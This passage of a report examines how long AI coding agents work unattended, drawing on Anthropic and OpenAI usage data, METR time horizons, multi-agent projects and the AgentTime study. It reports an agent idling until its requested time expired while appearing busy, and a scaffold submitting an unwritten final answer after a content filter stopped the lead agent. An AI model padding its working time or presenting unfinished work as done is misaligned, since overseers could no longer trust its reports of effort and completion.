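Anthropic also compares the longest turns, then about 42 minutes, with the nearly five hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate, while warning that the two aren't directly comparable. Most of this difference disappears once we convert human time to running time. If the model works four times as fast as a human, a five-hour task takes it 75 minutes. Most users would also want the agent to succeed more than half the time. Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon was about 42 minutes of human time, or roughly ten minutes of running time at that speed. The longest turns already lasted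 well beyond that. The median turn was far shorter, but many requests are small.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it act without approving each step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had stopped checking every action in advance and were watching for problems instead.

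People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). When Claude Code stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Many turns therefore end because the user knows or wants something that the agent can't find out. A more capable model would still need to ask some of these questions, whereas METR's tasks come with everything the agent needs.

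People can also use an agent heavily without leaving it alone for long. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 and reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's method for estimating how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

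In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a curve like METR's to the two rows, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a rough equivalent of a 50% time horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. It would have doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than on METR's new tasks, but the October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

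The two measures should differ because OpenAI's tasks come from real projects and a run with any intervention doesn't count as unaided, even if the researcher stepped in only because the plan had changed. The growth rate is also uncertain. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, which could have raised the success rate if they learned which tasks suit agents, or lowered it if they tried more ambitious ones.

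Success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve models.

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention.

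Outside OpenAI's research teams, people are also delegating longer tasks. OpenAI reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour. The figure measures what people ask for, not how often the agent succeeds or whether they let it run unattended.

Total running time is even less informative about unattended work, because it adds together the hours of agents running at the same time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an October average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. At eight hours per workday, that is about 46 hours of running time in a 24-hour day. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

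According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. This is a broader measure than OpenAI's, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. It also depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

### Runs lasting a day or more

AI companies have announced much longer runs. In September 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. The Verge reported that in one such run it wrote about 11,000 lines of code for a chat app similar to Slack. Two months later OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests. That model can condense its earlier work when its context window is nearly full, so it can continue past the point where an older model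 would have run out of space.

METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is compatible with the 24-hour run. At four times human speed, a 24-hour run would correspond to about 96 hours of human work. On a METR-style curve with a steepness of 0.8, the model would complete a task of that length about 5% of the time. This estimate extends the curve far beyond METR's tasks, but it shows how a company that tries many long runs could announce a successful one even if most of them fail. The agent may also have spent much of the 24 hours correcting its own mistakes.

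Two projects from early 2026 are more informative because the companies published the code. In February, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost about $20,000. Even if all 16 agents had run day and night, the average session would have lasted less than three hours. Each new session started with a fresh context and continued the work from files that earlier sessions had left.

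The goal was unusually clear because C has a detailed standard and large collections of tests, and an existing compiler, GCC, could supply correct results for comparison. Carlini wrote no compiler code but put a lot of work into the tests and the loop that kept the agents going. When the 16 agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then set up a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only some files with the new compiler, so each agent could look for different bugs.

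The compiler the agents wrote had about 100,000 lines of code, could build Linux for three kinds of processor, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But it still needed GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimisation turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. The compiler is impressive evidence of what agents can do with good tests, but there is little reason to use it when GCC is available.

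The browser project used many more agents and produced a weaker result. In January the coding company Cursor reported that hundreds of agents using GPT-5.2 had spent close to a week building a web browser and had written over a million lines of code. Some agents planned, others did the tasks, and a judge decided whether to continue. People designed this structure after simpler ones failed. In an earlier version, 20 agents that used locks to share their work slowed to the output of two or three because most were waiting.

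Cursor's agents apparently weren't held to web standards as strictly as Carlini's were to the compiler tests, although those standards specify in detail how a browser should behave. Outside developers found that the published code didn't compile at first and relied on existing libraries to read web pages, even though Cursor had described the browser as built from scratch. After repairs, the browser could display simple sites, with visible faults. Later that month, a developer who steered a single agent throughout built a basic browser in about three days and 20,000 lines of code. The comparison suggests that a week of unattended work by hundreds of agents may be less useful than a few days of supervised work by one.

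### Asking an agent to work for a set time

An agent's running time also depends on when it decides to stop. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents could control how long they run. It took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and added an instruction to work for the full length of a requested time, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task with three different requested times, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. The study also asked agents to predict how long they would take with no requested time, and compared the predictions with separate runs.

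| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | Predictions that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 1.9 times | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 5.0 times | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 12.1 times | 66% |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. The requested time affected it more on open-ended work, such as optimising a program, where there is always something left to improve. Swapping the two companies' scaffolds made much less difference than swapping the models.

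Finishing on time didn't necessarily mean working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 runs in which Astra had finished an agent task on time. In 11 runs, it was still improving the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and then told the computer to wait until the time was up.

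Asking a model to work for the longest time instead of the shortest left the score unchanged on nearly two thirds of tasks, raised it on about a quarter, and lowered it on about one in eight. If chance raised scores about as often as it lowered them, the extra time itself helped on only about one task in eight. In one of the clear exceptions, a computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

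The agents were also poor at predicting their own running time. All three had a median prediction of 15 minutes, but their median running times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. They were better at judging how long a finished run had taken, mainly because the record contained timestamps and other clues. When the researchers removed these, Sol's estimates went from typically being off by 7% to being off by a factor of more than five.

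Only four tasks had requests of more than 8.3 hours, so AgentTime is weak evidence about runs lasting a day. But it shows that an agent can appear busy for hours after it has stopped making progress, so measuring how much work it did requires checking the result.

### Where long runs go wrong

Counting steps has much the same problem as counting hours. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task that needs 20 operations into a run of 80. The agent that renamed its account, messaged the wrong person and waited for a reply took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. Runs of a simulated vending business can exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple.

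They therefore call a task long-horizon if its outcome depends on remembering earlier work, keeping track of how the task's parts depend on each other, or recovering from problems over repeated interactions. This is harder to measure than the number of steps, but it better explains why debugging is harder than doing a thousand separate sums.

Their analysis of 95 failed runs also shows why checking only the final result can waste so much time. The errors came early, and the median gap between an error and its visible effect was 67% of the run's length. In a ten-hour run with the same pattern, the agent would go wrong within two hours and the problem would appear more than six hours later. The runs in the study were much shorter, many with only about ten steps, so these proportions may not hold for day-long work.

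In 71 of the 95 runs, the original error was in the agent's goals, plans or information about the task. Going back to an earlier saved state would have fixed the problem in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. An early check by a person or a separate AI judge is more useful in such cases, if it covers the plan as well as the output.

Some failures had little to do with the agents' abilities. In 26 of 58 runs by one team of agents, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent. The scaffold then submitted a final answer that none of the agents had written, so anyone who looked only at that answer could have mistaken the crash for a completed task.
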